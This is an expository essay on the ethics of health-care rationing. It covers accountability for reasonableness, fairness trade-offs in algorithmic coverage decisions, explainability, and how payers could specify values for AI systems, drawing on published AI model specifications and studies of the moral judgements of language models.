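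Daniels and Sabin's solution relies on distinguishing a right decision from a legitimate one. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, illustrates this with a criminal trial. Someone who thinks the defendant was guilty can still accept an acquittal as legitimate if the trial was fair. The committee member who loses the argument over chemotherapy could accept the result in the same way. Asking patients for consent would not work here, because a patient can weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits to her but cannot consent on behalf of the people who would go without something else if she received it.

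### The four conditions

Heinrichs, in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, sets out the conditions in full. They require the following:

1. **Publicity.** The public must have access to decisions that limit care, directly or indirectly, and to the reasons for them.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons must reasonably explain how the organisation seeks "value for money" in meeting its population's varied health needs with limited resources. An explanation is reasonable if it appeals to evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another.
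3. **Revision and appeals.** People must be able to challenge decisions and have disputes resolved, and the organisation must have opportunities to improve its policies when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. **Enforcement.** Voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

A committee that refuses to fund the £40,000-per-QALY cancer drug could meet all four conditions. It would publish the refusal and the calculation behind it. Cost and benefit count as relevant reasons because even a patient who loses out can see that other patients need the money too, but a minister's wish to please the drug's manufacturer does not count. Patients, doctors and the manufacturer could challenge the refusal with new trial results, and a court or regulator could make the committee reconsider if it had ignored them. Wang (2017) argues in *From Wednesbury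 Unreasonableness to Accountability for Reasonableness* that closer scrutiny by the courts has forced NHS authorities to make better-informed rationing decisions.

NICE has historically based its procedures on the framework, according to *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*. Who sits on a committee also matters. Daniels discusses a study of two committees on new technologies, in which the heart committee's single lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three.

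The committee can start without a complete set of principles. Daniels expected committees to develop their reasons over time as they faced real cases. An automated system is less able to do this, because it must answer every request from its first day, including requests that raise a question nobody has discussed.

### Criticisms of the framework

Rid argues that the relevance condition rules out very little. Daniels's account is circular because it describes relevant reasons as those that fair-minded people would accept, and fair-minded people as those who look for reasons they can accept as relevant. In the chemotherapy case, there are relevant reasons both to pay, because the patients have no other options, and to refuse, because the money could be better used elsewhere. Rid concludes that the framework really works in two steps. A broad standard of justice first excludes some options,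 such as unjustified discrimination by race or gender, and the procedure then chooses among the rest.

In *Just health*, a 2009 reply to critics of his book of the same name, Daniels said that the book's later chapters should have made this view clear. He did not expect a fair process to produce agreement, and accepted that a committee might have to vote. He thought deliberation was still worthwhile because it can produce reasons that the losers also recognise as relevant. This is a reasonable defence of voting, but it implies that two fair committees could reach opposite decisions about the same drug.

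Heinrichs also reports objections from the philosopher Alex Friedman, who argues that reasonable people disagree about which reasons belong on the list. Someone who values all lives equally may want to ignore a patient's age, while someone who values all years of life equally will want to count it. Even people who agree on the list can disagree just as deeply about how much weight to give each reason.

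Badano (2017) argues in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* that outside pressure enters committees' decisions when they have no principle for balancing their criteria. Almost anything has some relevance to value for money, so committees collect long lists of criteria. NICE has weighed cost-effectiveness against severity, innovation, benefits at the end of life and special concern for children, among other things. Without a balancing principle, members rely on intuitions that they cannot fully explain to others.

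In 2005 newspapers and patient groups campaigned for the NHS to fund the drug Herceptin for early breast cancer, although European regulators had not yet licensed it for that use. One local NHS body that had refused to fund it reversed its decision after its staff met the health secretary. A body under that kind of pressure can usually find a respectable reason for its decision and publish it. Badano accepts that publicity and appeals help, but wants to replace relevance with a stricter test, in which decision-makers compare patients' claims in pairs and choose the option most acceptable to the person who likes it least. This is close to Frick's way of comparing the miners, and it raises the same difficulty about how much the number of people affected should count.

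Automation could reduce the problem Badano describes if the payer publishes the weights in its formula. But a model trained on a committee's past decisions would reproduce the members' intuitions and any effects of pressure on them, without anyone having to defend either.

### Comparing policy with judgements about cases

In *The ethical canary*, Charlton and DiStefano doubt that a fair procedure is enough to make a decision just. It is enough for a coin toss, because heads is morally no better than tails, but some coverage decisions are better than others. They suggest also testing whether an institution's policy is consistent with its judgements in individual cases.

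Charlton and DiStefano give the example of an insurer that has promised to treat similar cases alike and to cover new treatments only if they are likely to increase total health. The insurer then covers a cancer drug that fails its cost-effectiveness standard, even though it has rejected similar drugs before. It now has to amend its principles or standards, or reconsider the drug. They take this method of revision from Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. Principles and considered judgements about cases are adjusted until they support each other.

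They compare a lasting mismatch between policy and individual decisions to a canary falling ill in a coal mine, because it warns that something is wrong without showing what. A match is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since an insurer could apply a terrible policy with perfect consistency.

This test loses much of its value if policy and individual decisions merge, because it depends on people sometimes looking at a case and concluding that the policy is wrong for it. If a system derives every decision from the policy, the decisions will match the policy however bad it is. A payer that still wanted to be warned of a bad policy could ask the doctors who independently review its decisions what they think should happen to each patient, as well as whether the patient meets the criteria.

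### The published policy and the model's decisions

Suppose an insurer announces that it will cover a back injection for anyone who has completed six weeks of physiotherapy. It trains a model on past decisions to read doctors' notes and apply the rule. An auditor then finds that among patients who completed the six weeks, the model approves 95% of those with detailed notes and 70% of those with brief ones. In practice, coverage now depends partly on how much a doctor writes, a criterion the insurer has not published.

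Committee members can also depart from their stated reasons, but a committee makes one decision about a drug, and critics can read its explanation and argue with it. A model makes thousands of decisions, and a mismatch like this appears only when somebody compares many of them. To satisfy the publicity condition, the insurer would have to publish the results of such comparisons as well as its rule. Pak-Hang Wong, whose work Heinrichs discusses, proposes that institutions explain in plain language an algorithm's consequences and which groups it affects. An AI developer's published statement of values can likewise differ from how its model behaves.

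The choice to use a model needs a public justification too. Nyrup points out that hospitals and health service trusts choose diagnostic software for a whole population, although doctors use it with one patient at a time. In that respect the software resembles a screening programme more than a doctor's advice.

An insurer might object that doctors will tailor their notes to any test it publishes. That is a fair reason to withhold some details of how it detects fraud, but a poor one for withholding the difference between 95% and 70%, because doctors who learned of that difference would just write fuller notes.

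### Scores and learned weights as reasons

A refusal letter that tells the 52-year-old woman only that she scored 31 and needed 40 gives her nothing to agree or disagree with. If the score estimates how much the drug would help her, the letter could instead state that patients with her type of cancer gain about nine months on average, and that this is too little for the price. She could then dispute the estimate or argue that the price limit is too low.

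A learned weight is harder to turn into a reason. Suppose the model lowers a patient's score because she missed three appointments. Fair-minded people might accept this if the drug works only when patients take it on a strict schedule. They would probably reject it if they knew she had missed them while nursing her dying husband. The weight is the same in both cases, so reporting it accurately does not show whether it is justified.

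Heinrichs argues that approving every reason used by a procedure is not enough. The relevance condition concerns the reasons that decision-makers appeal to, but a procedure's results can depend on a characteristic that nobody included. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* describes Optum software that directed extra care to patients with the greatest predicted needs. The software had no information about race, but it used the cost of patients' care as a measure of need. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients because the health system had spent less on them. A committee could have approved the aim of helping those in greatest need without noticing this disparity.

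Heinrichs shows that this can happen without machine learning. An American policy for allocating kidneys was designed to get the most QALYs from each organ, so it favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Most donors were white, so Black patients received fewer transplants. A later policy gave tissue matching less weight, which narrowed the gap but produced less health overall.

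He therefore wants to amend the relevance condition so that institutions must measure how their criteria affect different groups. Algorithms can help with this even when they should not make the decisions. Optum's software was a bad way to allocate care, but studying it let researchers measure a historical inequality that had been difficult to see. When they used patients' health instead of past costs as the criterion, many more Black patients qualified for extra help.

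Measuring differences does not settle what to do about them. Wong's main argument is that plausible measures of fairness often conflict, so people have to choose between them through a political process. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It was equally accurate for Black and white people, but among those who did not reoffend, Black people were twice as likely to have received a high-risk label.

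The invented figures below show the same conflict in a system that decides who gets a treatment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who apply | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who would benefit | 50 | 32 |
| Approved | 50, of whom 40 benefit | 20, of whom 16 benefit |
| Refused | 50, of whom 10 would have benefited | 80, of whom 16 would have benefited |
| Share of approved patients who benefit | 80% | 80% |
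| Share of patients who would benefit but are refused | 20% | 50% |

Approvals and refusals are equally reliable in both groups, but a patient who would benefit is two and a half times as likely to be refused if she belongs to group B. The payer could approve more people in group B, but that would probably lower the share of approved patients who benefit. When the proportion of people who would benefit differs between the groups, no system that makes mistakes can equalise all of these rates.

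Wong proposes making the choice through accountability for reasonableness, with Badano's stricter test replacing its relevance condition. Heinrichs would add the measurements people need to choose sensibly. The two proposals would give a committee more work than Daniels and Sabin envisaged, because it would have to decide which inequality to accept as well as which reasons to allow.

### Accuracy and explanation

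People can measure a system's results without understanding how it works. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Just" accuracy?* that people should be able to understand a system that allocates organs. Researchers have built neural networks, models made of many layers of simple calculations, to predict how well a patient will do with a particular liver. These can be more accurate than simpler formulas but do not show how much each fact about the patient or donor contributed to a prediction.

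Rueda and colleagues consider this unfair to a patient who does not get a liver, even if the prediction was accurate. She may die as a result, so she has a strong claim to know why the decision was made. The hospital also cannot rule out that her address or occupation influenced it. Developers can remove these facts from the data, but a combination of medical variables may still reflect them. And if something goes wrong, it is hard to establish who was responsible.

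The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability. Doctors often prescribe treatments, such as lithium, without knowing exactly how they work, because experience and trials have shown that they are effective. London thinks medical AI should meet the same standard, and that insisting on explanations could make systems less accurate. Suppose an opaque system would keep 85 of every 100 liver recipients alive for five years, and an explainable formula would keep 80 alive. With the formula, five more of every 100 recipients would die within five years.

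Lang (2021), in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, discusses Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma's argument that doctors may use an opaque algorithm if it is reliably accurate and if they also apply their own expertise and respect the patient's choices. Lang agrees about the benefits but warns against blind deference to the algorithm.

The comparison with lithium is weaker for allocation than for treatment. A patient who takes lithium accepts the uncertainty for her own benefit, and her doctor can stop the drug if it fails. A patient passed over for a liver is harmed by a decision that benefits someone else. Reliability is also harder to check, because a hospital can observe how long recipients live but not how long the other patients would have lived with the same liver. A system can also accurately predict the wrong outcome, as the UK's five-year limit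 on counting benefits shows.

However, many members of the public seem to agree with London. Rueda and colleagues cite a study in which people valued both accuracy and explanation, but tended to give up explanation when the two conflicted in allocating scarce medical treatments. In another study, most members of two citizens' juries preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, although they preferred explanation in criminal justice.

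Rueda and colleagues accept opaque systems in some cases. If three livers are available for three compatible patients, nobody will go without, and the most accurate match may be best. When some patients will go without, they want the hospital to explain why it adopted the system, which ethical criteria guide it and what the developers did to prevent bias. They also want staff to treat the prediction as advice.

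A patient can judge whether it is fair to rank people by predicted survival without knowing how a neural network makes the predictions. She can also ask for evidence that the predictions are accurate for people like her. But she cannot learn from a general explanation of the system whether the hospital used an out-of-date blood test in her case. To challenge the decision, she needs to see the information the system used and have the system run again with any errors corrected.

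### One appeal in two systems

Suppose 1,000 people a year have the same cancer as the 52-year-old woman, and 200 of them share the test result that indicates the drug works unusually well for her. The payer has refused to cover the drug for anyone, because it considered only the average benefit.

| Patients | Number a year | QALYs gained by each | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with this cancer | 1,000 | 0.75 | £40,000 |
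| Those with the test result | 200 | 1.2 | £25,000 |
| Those without it | 800 | About 0.64 | About £47,000 |

In a committee system, her doctor sends the test result to a panel that considers exceptions. The panel reads the committee's published reasons, sees that her expected benefit is much larger, and approves the drug, which costs £30,000. The other 199 patients have an equally good case, but if only 20 of them appeal successfully, 179 don't get it for reasons unrelated to their health.

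A careful panel would therefore send the evidence back to the committee. Covering all 200 patients would cost £6 million a year and gain 240 QALYs. At £35,000 per QALY, the same money would buy about 171 QALYs elsewhere, so the committee would have a good reason to change its rule, though that might take months.

In an automated system, the software rejects the woman's request for the drug within seconds. Her doctor appeals, and a human reviewer agrees that she should have it. The payer can then respond in several ways.

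It can overrule the software in her case alone. The software will still refuse other patients with the same test result, so this has the same weakness as the panel's exception.

The payer can change the rule so that everyone with the test result qualifies. The software could apply the new rule at once, even to past refusals. But the payer would then be committing £6 million a year because of one reviewer's decision. If the test were misleading and these patients gained only the average 0.75 QALYs each, the drug would produce 150 QALYs instead of the 171 available elsewhere. *Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?* argues that when a decision about one patient uses shared resources, the agreement of that patient and her doctors is not enough to make it legitimate. The argument is much stronger when the decision covers 200 people.

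The payer can instead add her case to the model's training examples, which is the least predictable response. The model might learn that the test result matters, or it might start to approve more requests for patients her age, or for those whose doctors write the way hers does.

The best arrangement would separate the two decisions again. The reviewer would settle the woman's case at once, and the committee would decide whether to change the rule. The software could immediately count the other patients with the same test result, so the committee would know how many people its decision would affect.

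Even then, some patients would find it harder to appeal than others. Heinrichs describes a method that Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues developed to estimate what a person would have to do to reverse an algorithm's decision. They count a system as fair to groups only if reversing a decision is equally hard for each group. If only large cancer centres offer the test, a patient in a city may already have the result in her file, while one in a remote village must travel 100 miles to get it. The patient in the village might never appeal, and a payer that looked only at how often appeals succeed would then miss her.

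### Enforcement when the rule changes often

A committee's decision may stay in place for years, which gives a court time to review it, but a payer could update its model every month. By the time a court reviewed the decision to refuse the woman, the payer might no longer be using the version that produced it. The payer would need to keep each version and the information it received so that a court could reconstruct the decision.

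Someone also has to decide which updates count as changes of policy. Correcting how a model reads dates is ordinary maintenance, although it may alter some decisions. Suppose a payer tests an update on 10,000 old requests and finds that it would refuse 200 patients whom the current version approves. If the patients' circumstances and the written rule are the same, adopting the update would limit care in a new way, and under the publicity condition the payer would owe the public an explanation.

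A payer that changes its rule often can also treat similar patients differently. Rid raises this problem for an insurer that gives different weights to the same considerations at different times. Each decision might rest on relevant reasons, but a patient refused in July could fairly ask why the insurer approved someone just like her in March. A payer could reduce the problem by testing each update on past successful appeals. Its engineers would then find out before release if an update would refuse the 52-year-old woman again.

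Daniels and Sabin allow either voluntary or public regulation. Voluntary regulation is less convincing here because the payer controls the model, the records and the tests. Nyrup suggests that legislators could require private technology companies to set up decision-making bodies that follow the four conditions, or could place such bodies within regulators. Such a body could not examine every update in detail, but it could set a limit, such as 50 new refusals per 10,000 test requests, and require the payer to justify any larger change before it affects patients.

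## Specifying values for a system that decides many cases

A payer that tests an update on 10,000 old requests needs some account of which answers are right. Value specification means writing that account, whether as rules, as a quantity for the system to maximise, or as a document that developers use in training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how their general-purpose AI models should behave. Neither company wrote its document for health insurers, but Anthropic's includes an idea that insurers also need: a model that answers one person is also deciding how to answer everyone who asks the same thing.

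### Imagining 1,000 users

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, a few may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe. The information is also easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. It should be more hesitant if they ask for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

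Claude cannot tell which of the 1,000 users it is talking to, so its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The best policy depends on how many users would do harm and how much they could do. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse them. It can help with other tasks even if most users have bad intentions, provided those users could do little harm.

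A payer could use the exercise to decide how far to trust doctors' letters. Suppose 1,000 letters report the test result that raises the expected benefit of the £30,000 cancer drug to 1.2 QALYs, and the model cannot check the result. If 800 letters are accurate and the other 200 patients would gain only 0.64 QALYs each, the average gain is about 1.09 QALYs and the drug costs about £27,600 per QALY. At a limit of £35,000 per QALY, the payer should approve all 1,000 requests, as it should whenever at least 39% of the letters are accurate.

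But the exercise leaves out the people who would lose from the decision. Approving all the requests would cost £30 million, and the patients who would go without other care as a result have not sent letters. Some do not yet know they are ill. Imagining more letters does not help, because the ratio of benefit to cost is the same for 1,000 approvals as for one. The model also has to know what the money could achieve elsewhere.

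### Rules and judgement in the two companies' documents

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. Rules are predictable and violations are easy to spot, but rules can produce bad results in situations nobody foresaw. Training a model on a narrow rule may also change its behaviour more widely. For example, they suggest that a model trained to always recommend professional help to people who discuss their emotions, even when this is not in those people's interest, might learn that it is the kind of system that puts protecting itself above the person it is talking to. A payer that trained a model to ignore distressing details in doctors' letters would need to check for a similar side effect.

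Anthropic favours rules when mistakes would be very harmful, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. Rationing clearly meets the last condition. However, Claude's few absolute prohibitions cover things like helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and none covers the allocation of care. For most decisions, Claude has to weigh values that are listed in no particular order, including individual wellbeing, protection of vulnerable groups, and equal and fair treatment. A patient who needs a rescue could appeal to the first two, and patients waiting for preventive care could appeal to the third.

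If a payer used Claude to review requests, Claude would normally put the payer's instructions above the doctor's wishes. One exception is when following the payer's instructions would cause significant harm to a third party. Refusing a request under the payer's criteria might shorten the patient's life by nine months, so Claude would have to judge whether the exception applied.

In late November 2026, the introduction on the web page for Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* was still almost the same as in the January document. It said that the constitution covers general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built for insurers might be one of those.

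OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

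In rationing, these two values could conflict. Approving a drug foreseeably takes treatment away from other patients, but a model can read only about the circumstances of the patient in the letter. A new subsection on context covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A payer would still have to tell the model how much weight to give people who are not in the conversation.

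### From a budget to a rule for one patient

Economists have a standard way to specify values for such a system. Suppose a payer has a budget B, and treating a given patient costs c and brings a health benefit b. Let x be 1 if the payer treats that patient and 0 if it does not. The payer chooses x for each patient to maximize the total benefit, the sum of bx, while keeping the total cost, the sum of cx, within B.

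The payer cannot solve this one patient at a time, because every approval leaves less money for everyone else. The solution is to charge each treatment for the money it uses, at a rate of λ (lambda) units of health per pound. The payer then maximises:

total of bx − λ × (total of cx − B)

Rearranging gives:

total of (b − λc)x + λB

The last term is the same whatever the payer decides, and each of the others depends on only one patient. The payer should therefore treat a patient if b is greater than λc, or in other words if:

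b ÷ c > λ

The right value of λ is the one at which approvals just use up the budget, and it measures the health that the last pound buys. If λ is lower than this, the payer approves more than it can afford, and if it is higher, the payer has money left over.

λ is the reciprocal of the cost-effectiveness threshold, so a limit of £35,000 per QALY makes λ about 0.029 QALYs per £1,000. The system refuses the cancer drug for the average patient, who gains 0.025 QALYs per £1,000, but approves it for the 52-year-old woman with the test result, who gains 0.04.

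A system given λ can decide one request without seeing the others and still make the choice that a committee with the whole list would make. This is the valuation part of the merger claim in its simplest form, since a single number is enough to apply the policy to each case.

If 100 patients have the same ratio of benefit to cost and the payer can afford only 60 of them, λ does not determine which 60 to fund. Requests arrive throughout the year, so the payer has to set λ from a forecast. If more people fall ill than it expected, it must raise λ or overspend. The derivation also adds up benefits to different people, which contractualists such as Frick think is the wrong way to compare their claims.

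### Ten rescues or 100 preventive treatments

Suppose the payer has £100,000. Ten patients need a rescue treatment for an immediate threat to their lives, and 100 others could have a preventive treatment.

| | Cost of each | Life-years gained by each | Number £100,000 buys | Total life-years | Life-years per £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | £10,000 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Prevention | £1,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

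Treating everyone would cost £200,000, so the payer has to choose. If every life-year counts equally, the payer should spend everything on prevention. Any λ between 0.4 and 0.5 life-years per £1,000 produces this result.

However, only the rescue patients are identified. Suppose the payer multiplies the life-years of identified patients by 1.5. Rescue now scores 0.6 per £1,000 and prevention still scores 0.5, so with λ at 0.55 the whole budget goes to rescue. The payer gains 60 weighted life-years instead of 50, but only 40 actual life-years. In this example, raising the weight past 1.25 moves the money from prevention to rescue all at once.

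A single exception seems to do little harm. If the payer gives up ten preventive treatments to rescue one patient, it gains four life-years and loses five, a net loss of one. If it replaces all the preventive treatments this way, it loses ten life-years overall, a fifth of the total.

Each of those swaps loses one life-year, so someone who thinks the first rescue is worth that loss needs a reason to refuse the tenth. Perhaps one rescue is enough to reassure people that their community values life, or perhaps drug companies raise their prices once they expect rescues. Without such a reason, thinking of the decision as a policy reveals the total loss, which a doctor who approves one rescue never sees, but does not make the decision any worse.

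The weight also stops affecting the ranking if everyone is identified. Suppose a predictive model identifies all 100 prevention patients and their expected gains stay the same. Prevention then scores 0.75 and rescue 0.6, the same ratio as with no weight, so prevention ranks first. The payer must also raise λ, because at 0.55 all 110 patients would qualify and it would spend twice its budget.

If the model identifies only 50 of the prevention patients, they are treated first, followed by five of the rescue patients, for a total of 45 life-years. The other 50 prevention patients get nothing, although treating them would do more good per pound than the rescues.

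### Four specifications

A payer could write its values in at least four ways.

| Specification | Instruction | What £100,000 buys | Life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral weights | Count every life-year equally | 100 preventive treatments | 50 |
| Fixed premium | Multiply identified patients' life-years by 1.5 | 10 rescues | 40 |
| Rule with limited human exceptions | Count every life-year equally, but let a panel of people approve up to two rescues | 2 rescues and 80 preventive treatments | 48 |
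| Different values at each level | One system applies the payer's limit, and another argues for each patient | 100 preventive treatments, unless the arguments change the estimates | 50 |

If the values differ at each level, the patient's system can argue for treatment but must not have the power to approve it. Otherwise it would approve everything that helped anyone, and the payer would again spend £200,000.

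OpenAI divides responsibility for its aims in a similar way. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative. The models follow a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority.

### Consistency

Neutral weights treat patients with the same costs and benefits alike, regardless of who knows about them. A fixed premium does not, because it makes a prevention patient's chance of treatment depend on whether somebody has run a model on her records. Human exceptions go further and deliberately treat similar patients differently. The panel rescues two of the ten, and the other eight can fairly ask why. The panel could at least answer them if it published its criteria or drew lots. Different values at each level lead two systems to disagree openly, as a defence lawyer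 and a judge might, but this is not a contradiction.

A model can contradict itself even when its specification is consistent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small language models on scenarios such as a conflict between fairness and efficiency in sharing limited resources. The models had to reason from one ethical approach at a time: following moral rules, producing the best outcome, or acting as a virtuous person would. For each approach, the researchers asked three differently framed questions about the same scenario. AI agents and human annotators then translated the answers into formal logic so that the researchers could check each pair for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the scenario and approach.

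This is a warning, but it does not show how often a payer's system would contradict itself. The three models are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The questions emphasized slightly different moral conflicts, so some of the differences may have been reasonable. The translation into logic could also have introduced errors. An instruction such as "approve anything below £35,000 per QALY" leaves much less to interpretation than "produce the best outcome".

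### Incentives to supply moving stories

Under neutral weights, a patient's story helps them only if it changes the estimate of what treatment would achieve. Doctors still have a reason to exaggerate the medical facts, but a photograph of the patient's children would not help the patient's case.

If the payer counts people as identified once it knows their names and stories, the photograph could add a fixed premium of 50% to her score. Patients would then send in stories until nearly everyone had the premium and it cancelled out. Until then, people without an energetic doctor or family would be in the same position as the 50 prevention patients whom the model did not identify. The payer could avoid most of this by basing the premium on measured risk. That would also be closer to the views of philosophers who would rescue the trapped miner because he is in danger, not because of his story.

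The limit of two rescues stops patients' stories from raising the total cost, but ten patients now compete before the human panel for two places, and the most appealing may win. If the systems at each level have different values, the patient's system could write a persuasive letter for every patient, which would help those whose doctors write badly. The payer's system would then have to read thousands of letters designed to change its decisions.

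There is evidence that such letters could work. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions broke a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". They then added one of three kinds of detail:

- the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life
- a vivid description of the suffering that breaking it would relieve
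- a personal relationship, so that the hostages in one dilemma became the decision-maker's own family

The available actions and their main consequences stayed the same. Without the extra details, 19 of the 22 models followed the rule in most dilemmas. Adding the details made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. The stated benefits had the largest effect on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that responded most to suffering and relationships. Letting models reason before answering made little difference.

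Models that started out strict shifted about as much as lenient ones. A payer that has tested a model on bare medical facts therefore cannot assume the model will follow the rule as closely when given a full letter. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to the details than their older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive.

Sauter and Schirmer found that people shift too when they surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. A personal relationship made respondents 12 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action, compared with about 11 points for suffering and 8 for stated benefits. The models' average order was the reverse.

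If a shift of ten percentage points carried over to rationing, a payer would approve 100 more of every 1,000 requests that failed its criteria. For the cancer drug, those approvals would cost £3 million and produce about 11 fewer QALYs than spending the money elsewhere.

The study's result may not carry over. Most people feel more strongly about killing than about a price limit, and many would say that people are right to do more for their own family. Every detail in the study also favoured breaking the rule, so the study does not show whether a reminder about the patients who would lose out could push models back towards following the rule. This is worth testing, because a payer could easily add such a reminder to every request.

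Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could raise or lower a model's sensitivity by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They suggest that a legal AI system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. A payer could similarly make its own system less sensitive and the patient's more sensitive, but it would have to check that its own system still took relevant test results into account.

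A simpler precaution is to use two programs. The first extracts the cost and expected benefit from the letter, and the second applies the limit without access to the letter. The first would still need some personal details, such as why the woman missed her appointments.

### Errors shared by every copy

When one model handles every request, its copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a payer makes 10,000 decisions a year and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. On average 500 will be wrong, whether 100 people make the decisions or one model does. But the number in a particular year can be much further from 500 if the errors are correlated. For n decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong and a correlation ρ (rho) between the errors in any two of them, the standard deviation of the share that are wrong is:

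√[p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

| Correlation between errors | Average share wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 5% | 6.9 percentage points |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 21.8 percentage points |

The payer can expect between 450 and 550 wrong decisions in nearly every year if errors are independent. If errors are identical, it has a 95% chance of getting every decision right and a 5% chance of getting them all wrong. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the number of wrong decisions over 30 times as variable as it would be with independent errors.

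Under neutral weights, the main danger is a mistake about costs or benefits that is shared across cases. If the model estimates the gain from prevention at 0.39 life-years instead of 0.5, prevention ranks just below rescue and the whole budget moves to rescue. The payer then loses a fifth of its life-years because one estimate was off by 22%. A fixed premium for rescue makes the result sensitive to another number, since a weight of 1.24 yields 50 life-years and a weight of 1.26 yields 40. A hundred doctors, each using a private weight, would be unlikely to all cross that threshold at once.

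Letting a human panel make exceptions offers some protection against the model's mistakes, because the panel's members are less likely to share them. If they keep making the same exception, the payer has a reason to check its estimates. Exceptions work less well for prevention, because people who do not know they are at risk rarely appeal.

Giving two systems different values protects against shared errors only if the systems also differ in other ways. Suppose both are built on the same base model, which underestimates how well a drug works in women over 50. The patient's system will not challenge the estimate. To guard against this, the payer could require the patient's system to come from another developer, or ask independent doctors to check a sample of cases.

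### Room for moral disagreement

Neutral weights settle the dispute over rescue in favour of one side. They do so openly, and a legislature that disagreed could change them.

Many views do not fit a single number, so a fixed premium is less of a compromise than it looks. Daniels would need a weight barely above 1, just enough to break ties. Stefánsson would need a different weight for each population, depending on how much danger everyone else is in. No weight can represent Frick's view, which does not add claims together.

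Averaging people's preferred weights would not help much either. Suppose half the public want a weight of 1.1 and the other half want 1.5. The average is 1.3, and at that weight the whole budget goes to rescue, although at the first group's weight it would all go to prevention.

A limit on exceptions divides the money instead. With two rescues, a fifth of the budget goes to rescue and the rest to prevention, so both groups get something. People can also negotiate the size of the limit without agreeing on why rescue is important. Members of the panel may disagree about a case, and that disagreement is harder to reproduce with copies of one model. Askell and colleagues have a related concern that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society and make opinions more uniform.

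Different values at each level ensure that someone argues for the patient even after the committee has decided against her. But the disagreement will never change anyone's treatment if the payer's system always wins.

In the £100,000 example, the rule with limited exceptions seems the best of the four. It gives up two of the 50 life-years, but it lets people see some of the cases that the rule handles badly. If the payer can afford it, it could add a separate system to argue for patients. Neutral weights would be better if the panel mostly rewarded patients with good connections. The fixed premium is the worst option because its effect depends on how many people the payer happens to have identified, and a small change in the weight can change that effect completely.

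### Comparing a model's stated policy with its decisions

A payer that writes a specification for a model needs to check whether the model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. A payer could test a model against its own specification in the same way. If the model also advises the payer's committee, the payer should check whether that advice matches the model's decisions about patients.

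An experiment could do this in five steps:

1. Ask the model to advise a committee on whether to fund a drug for a population, at prices from £20,000 to £80,000 per QALY. Record the highest price at which it usually recommends funding, and ask what exceptions it would allow.
2. In separate conversations, give it requests for one patient with the same costs and benefits and only the medical facts. Record the highest price at which it usually approves.
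3. Add the patient's name, the ages of her children and an account of how the illness has affected them. In other conversations, add the same amount of irrelevant text, to check that length alone does not change the answer.
4. Add a test result that increases her expected benefit, which should change the answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the model's own advice from step 1 included in the prompt.

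Most of the prices in the test should be close to the model's limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A test that used only drugs at £5,000 and £500,000 per QALY would have the same weakness, because a model with nearly any set of values would approve the first and refuse the second.

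The wording of the questions also matters, because a committee might ask which option has the best consequences, while a reviewer asks whether a patient meets the criteria. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found that three small models represent questions about rules and questions about consequences differently in their activations, and that altering this representation changed their judgements. The finding is less certain for unfamiliar wording. On 32 newly written questions, Shi's method told the two kinds apart 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Even so, the researcher should ask about both the policy and the patient in both ways, so that a difference in wording isn't mistaken for a difference between policy and individual decisions.

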